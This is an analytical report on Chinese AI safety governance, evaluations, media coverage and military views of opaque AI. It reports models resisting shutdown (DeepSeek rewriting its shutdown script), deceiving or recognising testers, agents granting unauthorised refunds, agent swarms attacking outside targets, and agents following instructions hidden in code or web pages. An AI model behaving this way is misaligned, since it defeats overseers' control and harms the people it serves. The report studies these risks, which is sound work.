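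That conclusion no longer holds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that leading models have since carried out multistep attacks on their own in test networks without active defenders. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also got around a British test environment by August. A Chinese developer can still truthfully say that its model trails the best American ones, but that doesn't make the model harmless.

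### CAICT's ranking

In a November 2025 study, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, turned the "not yet" argument into a method for ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. Severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems get high priority. Chatbots that leak data in certain industries get medium priority, because such leaks are likely and the technology is mature but the harm is fairly limited. Loss of control of AGI is "medium-low", because CAICT rates its severity as very high but its near-term likelihood and technological maturity as low. Proof-of-concept applications and risks of narrow scope can be ranked lowest.

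This ranking is defensible. Regulators have limited staff, and they know much more about what to require of a company whose chatbot leaks medical records than of a system that doesn't exist. CAICT also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, so it didn't dismiss the risk.

But a harm's priority should depend on its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose a disaster that would kill ten million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given year. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, more than almost any data leak could cause. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is a hundredth of a death a year, and the data leak should take priority. Either probability could be described as "low". Nobody can estimate the real probability well, which is a reason for caution about both conclusions.

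The maturity score also overlaps with likelihood, because an immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon. The scoring therefore marks loss of control down twice for being a future risk.

If reliable tests for a dangerous system take five years to develop and the system arrives in four, a regulator that waits for the likelihood to rise will start too late. A low near-term likelihood is a good reason to postpone inspections and fines, but not research. Huang Tiejun has consistently expected AGI only around 2045, yet he has called for investing as much in responding to the risks as in development. He and CAICT differ about how early to begin that work, though perhaps not much about dates.

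CAICT may also need to revise its ranking under its own rule, because models that resist shutdown or deceive testers now exist, so milder forms of loss of control already "appear in current systems". The November study classified some of this behavior as "alignment resistance", a category of frontier risk listed alongside self-awareness. For self-awareness, it cited AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language, which is weak evidence because programmers can make two programs exchange data in any format.

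CAICT's attention to these subjects has been uneven. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, but its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations. The November study doesn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed them.

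### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets two thresholds for AI risk. A "red line" marks an intolerable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. A model below both is in the green zone and suitable for routine use. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The framework is voluntary.

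The first edition, from July 2025, covered 18 Chinese and foreign models and seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached it for self-replication and for deception, and most models did for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Newer models scored worse on safety than older ones in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. These models are now well over a year old, so the results are weak evidence about the safety of current ones.

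The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including Chinese ones from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu and American ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One experiment, on agents that learn on the job, gave 11 models a memory of past cases and the feedback each had earned, then a new request. It covered 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For example, an agent that had learned that customers give good ratings for refunds might offer one that nobody authorised.

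Without the memory, ten of the 11 models did nothing unsafe in customer service, and the other acted unsafely in 10% of cases. With it, ten models acted unsafely in 90–100% of cases. Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero, both in customer service and in the other three fields. A written safety warning cut the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in customer service, and two Chinese models acted unsafely more often in sales when given the warning.

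The sample is small, roughly ten cases per field, and another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the answers. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dismiss because it was nearly the same for every developer. Tests on the day of release would have missed the problem because it appeared only after the agents had gathered experience.

A larger test, with 371 tasks, offered agents code from the internet with malicious instructions hidden in it. The agents adopted the code in between 82% and 95% of attempts. After a warning, the rate fell to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only to 83% for ByteDance's Doubao and 87% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The rate for xAI's Grok 4 fell only to 70%, so the difference isn't simply between American and Chinese models.

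Liu and colleagues also found a kind of opacity outside the neural network. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, stores what it learns in notes, logs, program code and the files that define its character, so even reading every parameter of the underlying model would not reveal what the agent had learned since it was installed.

The researchers classify the memory experiment under "uncontrolled AI R&D". This label is misleading because it suggests AI that builds better AI, while the agent in the experiment hands out refunds. A low or high score in that category is therefore poor evidence about runaway AI research.

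### Concordia AI's monitor and the DeepSeek test

Concordia AI tracks leading models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its Risk Index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards hold, so a very capable model can still score low. An earlier report from the platform, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, found that the highest recorded index had risen within a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and then fell.

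The 2026 results are more worrying. In May Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. By August the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may reflect a change in measurement, because Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026, examines one model in more detail. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the report but had no say over the tests or findings, and the fee didn't depend on the outcome. Such reports are unusual in China, as the SemiAnalysis count in China Economic Review showed.

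In all five areas tested, DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models. This gives the "not yet" argument some support. The model could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, for instance, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself.

However, when the model faced being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases, and in 12% when guardrails (protective software around the model) were on. Downloaded weights don't include the guardrails, so the 40% figure is closer to what somebody running a private copy might see. Attackers who kept adapting their requests also lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

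The 40% is hard to interpret because DeepSeek's model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown test. It may have behaved better than it otherwise would, or treated the scenario as a game and rewritten the script more readily. Concordia tested the model from outside, by sending requests and reading the answers, so it is hard to tell which happened.

Thorbecke (2026) judges in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. Asia Society's contacts were less positive earlier that year, saying that most leading Chinese laboratories regard safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, is one exception. Three of its contributors wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia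 staff.

### More papers, limited influence

Concordia also counts Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 a month over the preceding half-year and identified 11 key research groups. The 2026 edition found 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

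Monthly output of safety papers has thus nearly quadrupled in two years, though this compares a half-year average with a single month, April, which may have been busy. AI research overall has also grown quickly, so safety's share of it may have risen much less. Counting papers also gives one on refusing rude requests the same weight as one on detecting deception. Lack of money also limits people outside the big institutions. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money".

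More papers don't necessarily mean more influence over policy. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate sets the Party's control over information and society against the speed of adoption. She places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control and the economic ministries on the side of speed. Researchers who worry about frontier risks have far less institutional authority than either side. That seems right for now, although Zhou Bowen's standards group is one place where they could gain more.

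### Self-improvement under other names

Foreign analysts can also miss relevant Chinese work because they search for the wrong words. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues this about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI. TC260 now warns about this loop, and many people at American laboratories expect it to lead to AGI, with automated coding as the first step.

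Leading Chinese scientists mostly describe another route to AGI, in which a system perceives the world, predicts how it will respond, acts on it through a robot body, and learns from the result. Andrew Yao regards such "embodied" AI as crucial for machines to understand the physical world, and both Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen place it at the final stage of AGI development. Zhang Ya-Qin adds a biological stage after that. Robots learn slowly and cost money, so anyone who holds this theory will expect AGI later than many Americans do. This may partly explain why Chinese institutions think loss of control is unlikely soon.

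Qian argues that laboratories can build the software loop whatever their scientists believe about robots. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环), a system that feeds records of an agent's work straight back into training. The institute reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies consider purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organisation used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, 递归自我改进. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automated coding pays for itself, and state-backed laboratories have good reason to describe their work in the language of official programmes for adopting AI.

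*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers systems that revise their own outputs, adapt the software around them, train on data they generate, and conduct AI research. A search for one phrase would miss much of this work in any language.

Her two examples are weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories have started a loop that speeds itself up. Google researchers were already using software to design neural networks in 2016. And a company can have AI write most of its code while people still choose the experiments and wait weeks for the results.

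The gap in vocabulary has also narrowed since she wrote. Recursive self-improvement was a topic at Concordia's forum in Shanghai in July 2026, where Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan spoke, and TC260 described AI improving recursively two months later. A foreign government trying to judge a Chinese laboratory's progress towards recursive self-improvement would still learn more from how much of the laboratory's research is done by AI, and whether each model shortens the time needed to develop the next, than from the term the laboratory uses.

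## How do Chinese media present Western warnings about AI?

Chinese media have reported some Western warnings about AI respectfully and denounced others, depending largely on what the warning says about China. Technology sites often summarise or translate a Western essay carefully but leave out the passages about the Communist Party. State outlets are more likely to respond to those passages, as they did in September 2026.

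### A call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was starting to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's test agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

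Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, provided they could check compliance. But Amodei also wanted to preserve the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

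Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group, responded the next day with the commentary *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Taking aim at China's AI! America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script". The same day, the minister of state security published his essay on the dangers of AI, and a day later TC260 released version 3.0 of the Framework, with its own warning about AI that improves itself. These positions are compatible, since Global Times accepted that AI might get out of control but objected to Amodei's remedy.

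Foreign reports made the response sound more official than it was. Stan's headline attributes the Cold War charge to "Beijing", but a newspaper made it. Stan also reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" of American technological hegemony. But the Global Times article cited for this describes a ministry statement from days before the essay, about a different American accusation. The foreign ministry did respond, but more mildly. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that stoking fear, confrontation and vicious competition harms global AI governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026). The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) notes that Donald Trump and Xi were due to meet within days and were expected to discuss AI governance.

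### The Global Times argument

The commentary begins by claiming that Amodei hid measures against China in an essay about safety. It lists a ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and better protection against the theft of model weights. The list is accurate, but Amodei did not hide the measures. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an English-language report, counts 12 mentions of China in the essay and quotes his hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

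Anthropic had taken this position before. Speaking for the company, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate. In a paper on US–China competition, Anthropic wrote that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in AI.

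Global Times next argues that Amodei wants to seize China by the throat (卡脖子) first and negotiate a conditional joint slowdown later. This is mostly fair. Amodei wrote that the three steps don't have to happen strictly in order, but he was clear that the United States should negotiate while it is ahead.

The commentary then calls loss of control a problem shared by all humanity and accuses Amodei of politicising it. This is the weakest part of the argument, because rivals can cooperate on a shared danger while still competing. Washington and Moscow did so when they agreed to limit their nuclear weapons but kept thousands. A plan that favours one side may be unfair or unlikely to succeed but still be a sincere attempt to reduce the danger.

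A Global Times commentary concludes that Amodei's "real purpose" (真正目的) is to hold back Chinese AI, protect an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. Amodei does openly want to hold back Chinese AI, but nothing in the commentary shows that safety is a pretext. The evidence better supports the view of Hu Xijin, a former editor of the newspaper, who wrote in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) that he believed Amodei wanted both to remove the risk and to make a slowdown in frontier AI a cage for China.

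The charge of exclusion is only partly right. Amodei proposed talks with China, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. But under his plan, companies in democratic countries could agree on the first standards without China and then present them as the basis for talks.

Finally, Global Times argues that China supplies too much of the world's AI to be left out, and that cutting it off would raise the risk of losing control. The first claim is persuasive, since an American slowdown would achieve less if Chinese laboratories kept going at full speed. Global Times doesn't explain the second. Laboratories that don't talk to each other might repeat each other's accidents, but a shortage of chips might delay the first dangerous Chinese model, and nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

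The English report relies more on commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that cheap Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that companies gain political importance and a higher valuation when people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation. Western critics make similar arguments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive suggested slowing down. These are good reasons to want independent evidence, but they don't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

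Within days the newspaper had taken the argument too far. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts believe Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. If both policies count as containment, no American decision about the speed of AI development could count against the theory.

The Cold War label suits Amodei's September proposal far better than it suits other Western calls for a slowdown, which treat China as a partner. The AI Daily Brief describes a statement in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that Washington and Beijing negotiate a limit on new data centres.

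Some Western readers also thought Amodei's language would make cooperation harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled the country a "grave danger". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei asserted this danger more than he demonstrated it, and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest with China.

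The most practically important objection comes from the Chinese commentator Li Yuhua, whose *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) compares the offer of a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a famous feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. Li expects a slowdown to depend on model tests, monitoring of computing power and third-party checks. American companies already have standards for these, which could become the international template and restrict China's ability to catch up. On this view, even a technically sound inspection could work against China if only one side wrote the rules.

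### How four earlier essays fared

Chinese technology media had been much kinder to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026, even though he described the Communist Party as a grave threat in it. The outlet 新智元 (AI Era) called him "gentle and elegant". *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), a study published by the magazine AI Frontiers, found similar treatment of other Western essays.

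Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four essays on advanced AI. They included state media, financial news sites, accounts on the messaging service WeChat and threads on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. He recorded whether each source took a position on the essay and whether it mentioned competition between the United States and China. He doesn't say how he searched for the sources or whether anyone else checked his classifications.

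| Essay | Its treatment of US–China rivalry | Chinese sources | Share mentioning the rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Calls for an American "Manhattan Project" to stay ahead | 13 | Not given |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Expects rival states to deter each other | 6 | Not given |
| *AI 2027* | Tells the story of a race between the two countries | Over 20 | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Names the Communist Party as a threat | Over 20 | 18% |

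Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay and 43% mentioned US–China competition, usually in passing. The difference between the two most popular essays is probably partly due to how they are written. *AI 2027* is a story about a race, so it is hard to summarise without mentioning China. Amodei's essay is a survey of risks, so an editor can cut a paragraph without leaving an obvious gap.

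Duff gives examples of editors removing or softening references to China and the Party. The financial news provider 华尔街见闻 (Wall Street News) published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". A 新智元 post removed the Chinese half of *AI 2027*, giving an abridged timeline that did not mention China. Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these changes themselves, because the original essays are freely accessible in China and some sources discussed the passages openly.

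The cuts also make the 85% less impressive, because a writer can easily stay neutral about what is left after removing the claim that the Party threatens the world.

Sixty-one sources are enough to show that serious Chinese summaries of these essays exist and that several popular outlets cut the same kind of material, but too few to give reliable percentages for Chinese media as a whole. The sample was not random, and even with a random sample of that size, the true figure behind the 43% could lie anywhere between about 31% and 55%. The gap between 60% and 18% is unlikely to be due to chance, though it comes from only about 12 sources in one group and four in the other. Editors may also have ignored essays they found hostile or dull, which Duff's count of articles could not capture.

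Readership was large but specialised. Duff estimates that Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* reached more than a million readers in total, as did coverage of Amodei's essay, though only six of the 61 sources had more than 100,000 views. These figures don't measure what readers believed afterwards.

Duff concluded in May that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. The September coverage doesn't refute this, but it shows that state media can quickly produce a common line when a warning comes with demands for export controls. He would have seen little sign of this in his sample because state-affiliated outlets had barely covered the four essays.

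### Chinese for home readers, English for foreigners

Global Times presented the September essay differently in Chinese and English. The Chinese commentary is short and angry and cites no experts, while the English report is much longer and quotes three Chinese specialists. The English report also cites doubts about Amodei's motives from the BBC, The Atlantic and the Associated Press, which a foreign reader may trust more than a Chinese tabloid. People's Daily Online carried the English report on its foreign-language site the same day. A second English article that day, Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), argued that no "winner" of an AI race could escape its dangers and that countries therefore had to cooperate.

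Commentary for Chinese readers made the technology sound more alarming, but presented the danger as American. The news site Guancha, in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), cited a Reuters column suggesting that AI may already have begun to get out of control and that the United States should face this first. In *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026), Hu Xijin described American AI as an enormous brain on a feeble body, with so little useful work to do that it makes trouble out of boredom. He wrote that Chinese AI stays healthy because it works in factories, banks and hospitals.

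Hu also exaggerated Amodei's warning. Amodei had written that AI's self-improvement was starting and could outrun human control if left unchecked, but Hu told readers that Amodei said it had already begun to run out of control. Hu then dismissed as nonsense the suggestion that Chinese open models might carry a greater risk of loss of control. A reader who relied on him would come away more worried about American laboratories and with no reason to question Chinese ones.

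State television and China Daily, the main state newspaper in English, differed much less over Framework 3.0. China Daily published excerpts from a state television interview with the law scholar Wen Yuheng, who said that without safety, innovation "could become a potentially destructive force". The message was calm in both languages, but Chinese viewers also heard Wang Zhiwei admit that there were urgent gaps in testing, which was not in the excerpts. Similarly, Xinhua had dwelt on Xi's July remark about loss of control, which the foreign ministry's English summary omitted. Two examples are not enough to show a policy, and China Daily may have cut the interview to save space.

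China Daily will also report a Western-led warning when China isn't the target. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, respectfully covered a Washington seminar on Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, for which China had nominated or supported experts. Bengio's team had not accused China of anything, and Xu even quoted the finding that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, though it applies directly to China's best-known models.

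Most academic studies that systematically measure Chinese coverage of AI are older. A 2022 study by Zeng, Chan and Schäfer compared WeChat articles with People's Daily Online and found that both were largely optimistic and emphasized the economic benefits. The study predates ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence of how the same outlets cover agents or loss of control today.

### Lobsters on the home computer

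In early 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw prompted a different kind of warning, which reached a much wider public. Chinese users call it a "lobster" (龙虾). It acts on its owner's computer, so a mistake can expose files, messages and passwords.

On 5 February the industry ministry issued the first alert through its vulnerability database, about security holes in certain versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data. It also warned of malicious plug-ins and of agents that misunderstand what their owner wants. A week later the Ministry of State Security added, in a "safe lobster farming manual", that attackers could use OpenClaw to spread false information.

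AI Safety in China reports that the manual drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote), and that WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily article on the CNCERT alert over 100,000 times. Most of the sources in Duff's study had fewer than 100,000 views, and forwarding an article takes more effort than opening one.

The alerts probably spread for three reasons. They concerned a program that readers had already installed or were thinking about installing, and told them what could go wrong that week. The lobster joke made a dry subject easy to share. The alerts also had official approval, and an editor takes no political risk by repeating a ministry's warning, whereas an editor who translates an American essay on superintelligence has to decide how to handle its passages about the Party.

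The alerts also led CNCERT to write separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 to draft a guide that covers installation, configuration, use and removal. National standards for agents were already in preparation, and Concordia AI expects the episode to speed them up.

It is harder to tell how far people changed their behaviour. Hu Xijin wrote in September that nearly everyone he knew who used OpenClaw, or planned to, kept it on a separate computer so that it couldn't access their bank passwords. His acquaintances are hardly typical, and a second computer is expensive. It would limit what a misbehaving agent could steal from its owner, but an agent with an internet connection could still cause trouble for other people.

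## How do China's military and diplomats treat opaque weapons?

Chinese military writers worry that officers will misjudge AI systems whose reasoning they can't check. Chinese diplomats have concentrated instead on whether people can stop a weapon once it is running, though an opaque weapon that meets this standard can still kill the wrong people.

### An alarm without reasons

Suppose an AI system in an air-defence centre classifies an approaching aircraft as hostile with 94% confidence. The officer on duty has a minute to decide and can't see whether the system relied on the aircraft's speed, its radar signature or a quirk in the training data. She may shoot down an airliner if she trusts the system too much, or ignore a real attack if she trusts it too little.

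Officers faced both problems with much simpler machines. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen, after the batteries' computers misclassified the jets as missiles. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with more than five.

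A confident alarm can also be weak evidence of an attack. Suppose a system catches every real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, but a real attack comes on one day in a million. About 99% of its alarms would be false. An officer who could see what triggered an alarm would have some chance of spotting a false one.

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) discusses a case in which an AI proposes a plan that a general expects to fail, based on all his training. Without knowing the AI's reasons, he can't easily tell whether the plan is brilliant or the result of a malfunction.

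The danger grows when both sides use such systems. One side's AI could misclassify an exercise as preparation for an attack, its forces would go on alert, and the other side's AI might then flag the alert as a threat. Each officer may follow the rules and still contribute to an escalation that neither government chose.

### What Chinese military writers say

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls its programme for adopting AI "intelligentization" (智能化). *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study, examines 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020–2022 and focuses on 59 that discuss obstacles to that programme. PLA staff wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation.

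Some of these writers feared that people would reject recommendations they couldn't understand, while others feared over-reliance and accidental escalation. One warned against using poorly explainable algorithms in nuclear command or early warning.

Testing is the usual substitute for understanding how a system works, but several of the Chinese authors doubted it would be enough. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation a war might produce. China also hasn't fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data for training its systems, and data from exercises is a poor replacement. Still, Bresnick found that most of the authors favoured developing the weapons, which they saw as the PLA's best chance of overtaking the United States.

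A May 2020 commentary in the PLA's newspaper (PLA Daily, 2020) described how these risks could lead to war. It compared military AI to a prisoner's dilemma (囚徒困境) in which no great power dares to fall behind, so each fields systems it knows are unreliable. It added that AI shortens the time an opponent has to respond, which greatly increases the temptation to strike first (先发制人).

Rong and Hu took the argument further in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), published in the same newspaper. Both work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They expected artificial general intelligence to reduce some miscalculation but to create an "artificial intelligence fog" because it is opaque and unpredictable. They also asked whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves.

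Rong and Hu cite an experiment in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" in a simulated crisis. It tested models from 2023, which are a poor guide to current ones. Rong and Hu also attribute the experiment to Cornell University, though the researchers were mainly at Stanford, Georgia Tech and Northeastern.

Studies of PLA writing disagree about how common such worries are. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought emerging technologies could damage strategic stability. But Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI. Their study, for the American research organisation RAND, covered more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025.

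The disagreement probably comes partly from how the researchers chose their texts. Bresnick's search paired AI with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so it was bound to find authors who discussed them. The RAND team drew on 16 journals, most of them technical, where an engineer writing about drone formations has little reason to discuss nuclear crises. Rong and Hu's article appeared during the period RAND studied, so the subject was discussed then, although the article's translator found no visible follow-up.

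Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the PLA is uninterested in these risks, discusses them in classified journals or leaves them to civilians. They did find concern about smaller failures, including invented facts, "information cocoons" that hide other explanations from a commander, and errors so unlike human ones that users overlook them. They found no article specifically on making military AI politically reliable, although the CAC tests chatbots for political reliability. The PLA may take this reliability for granted.

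*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed over 370 PLA Daily articles and found admissions of malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. PLA Daily also called AI sycophancy, which CAICT has tested in civilian models, a "severe threat", as Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A commander who already expects an attack could receive false confirmation from a machine he believes is neutral.

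### The commander decides

PLA Daily's standard answer to these problems is to leave the decision to a person. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes an article proposing that humans plan and AI execute, with commanders making the final decisions to guard against errors from AI's "black-box nature".

This safeguard does more to establish who is responsible than to reduce error. A commander who sees only a recommendation and a confidence score has little basis for overruling the recommendation. The safeguard works if he has other information, as Petrov did, and enough time to use it.

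PLA Daily often repeats the promise that human commanders will have the final say over AI. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles published since 2018. The number that explicitly made this promise rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the promise appears more often mainly because the newspaper covers the subject more. Lim counted keywords and didn't read every article closely. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, runs the newspaper, so the count reflects the official line rather than officers' private beliefs.

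Purges have made the promise harder to keep. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into two of the most experienced generals, which left the commission with only two of its seven members, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim thinks Xi may be counting on AI to make up for commanders he doesn't trust. That is speculative, but the PLA is certainly trying to buy AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of its procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, which covered command, surveillance and targeting.

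Fear inside the PLA could also corrupt the data used to train its models. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may exaggerate his unit's readiness, and a model trained on such reports will repeat the exaggeration in a form that looks objective. Lim found no PLA Daily article that made this connection. Many officers may see it but be unable to publish it.

### The papers of 2021 and 2022

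In December 2021, China submitted its position paper on military AI to a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Chinese diplomats asked countries, especially major powers, not to pursue absolute military advantage through AI. They wanted weapons to stay under human control, people to bear ultimate responsibility, and operators to be properly trained. They called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, wording similar to Xi's three adjectives. They also opposed artificial barriers to technology, so the paper was also an argument against export controls.

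China's working paper of July 2022 is more precise. It proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, and gave five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind. The table applies them to a hypothetical armed drone that circles an area, uses a neural network to identify missile launchers, and attacks without human approval. Nobody can explain why it mistakes one lorry for a launcher and ignores another. But its software doesn't change in flight, and an operator can recall it by radio until it attacks.

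| Characteristic | Meaning in China's 2022 paper | The opaque drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguable, since the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No, though it may make mistakes |
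| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No |

The drone clearly has only one of the five characteristics. The paper doesn't plainly state whether a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, but readers usually assume that it must. On that reading, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want, because few generals would order a weapon that they can't stop, that kills indiscriminately and that develops unexpectedly.

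None of the five characteristics concerns whether anyone can explain the weapon's choices. Evolution comes closest, but a network can be just as opaque after it stops learning.

Opacity matters more for the "acceptable" category. China requires these weapons to be reliable, open to suspension at any time, and able to comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. The drone can be suspended at any time, but its owner would have to show through testing that it meets the other two requirements. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process that nobody can explain can count as distinguishing fighters from civilians. A long record of accurate strikes would be evidence that it can, but only in conditions like those in the record.

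The ability to recall a weapon is also useful only if the operator has a reason to use it and a working radio link. He may not learn that a drone has mistaken a bus for a launcher until after it has hit the bus. Writers in Bresnick's study worried that jamming would cut the links to drones, and some recommended giving the drones more autonomy for that reason. Following this advice would weaken the control that Chinese diplomats rely on.

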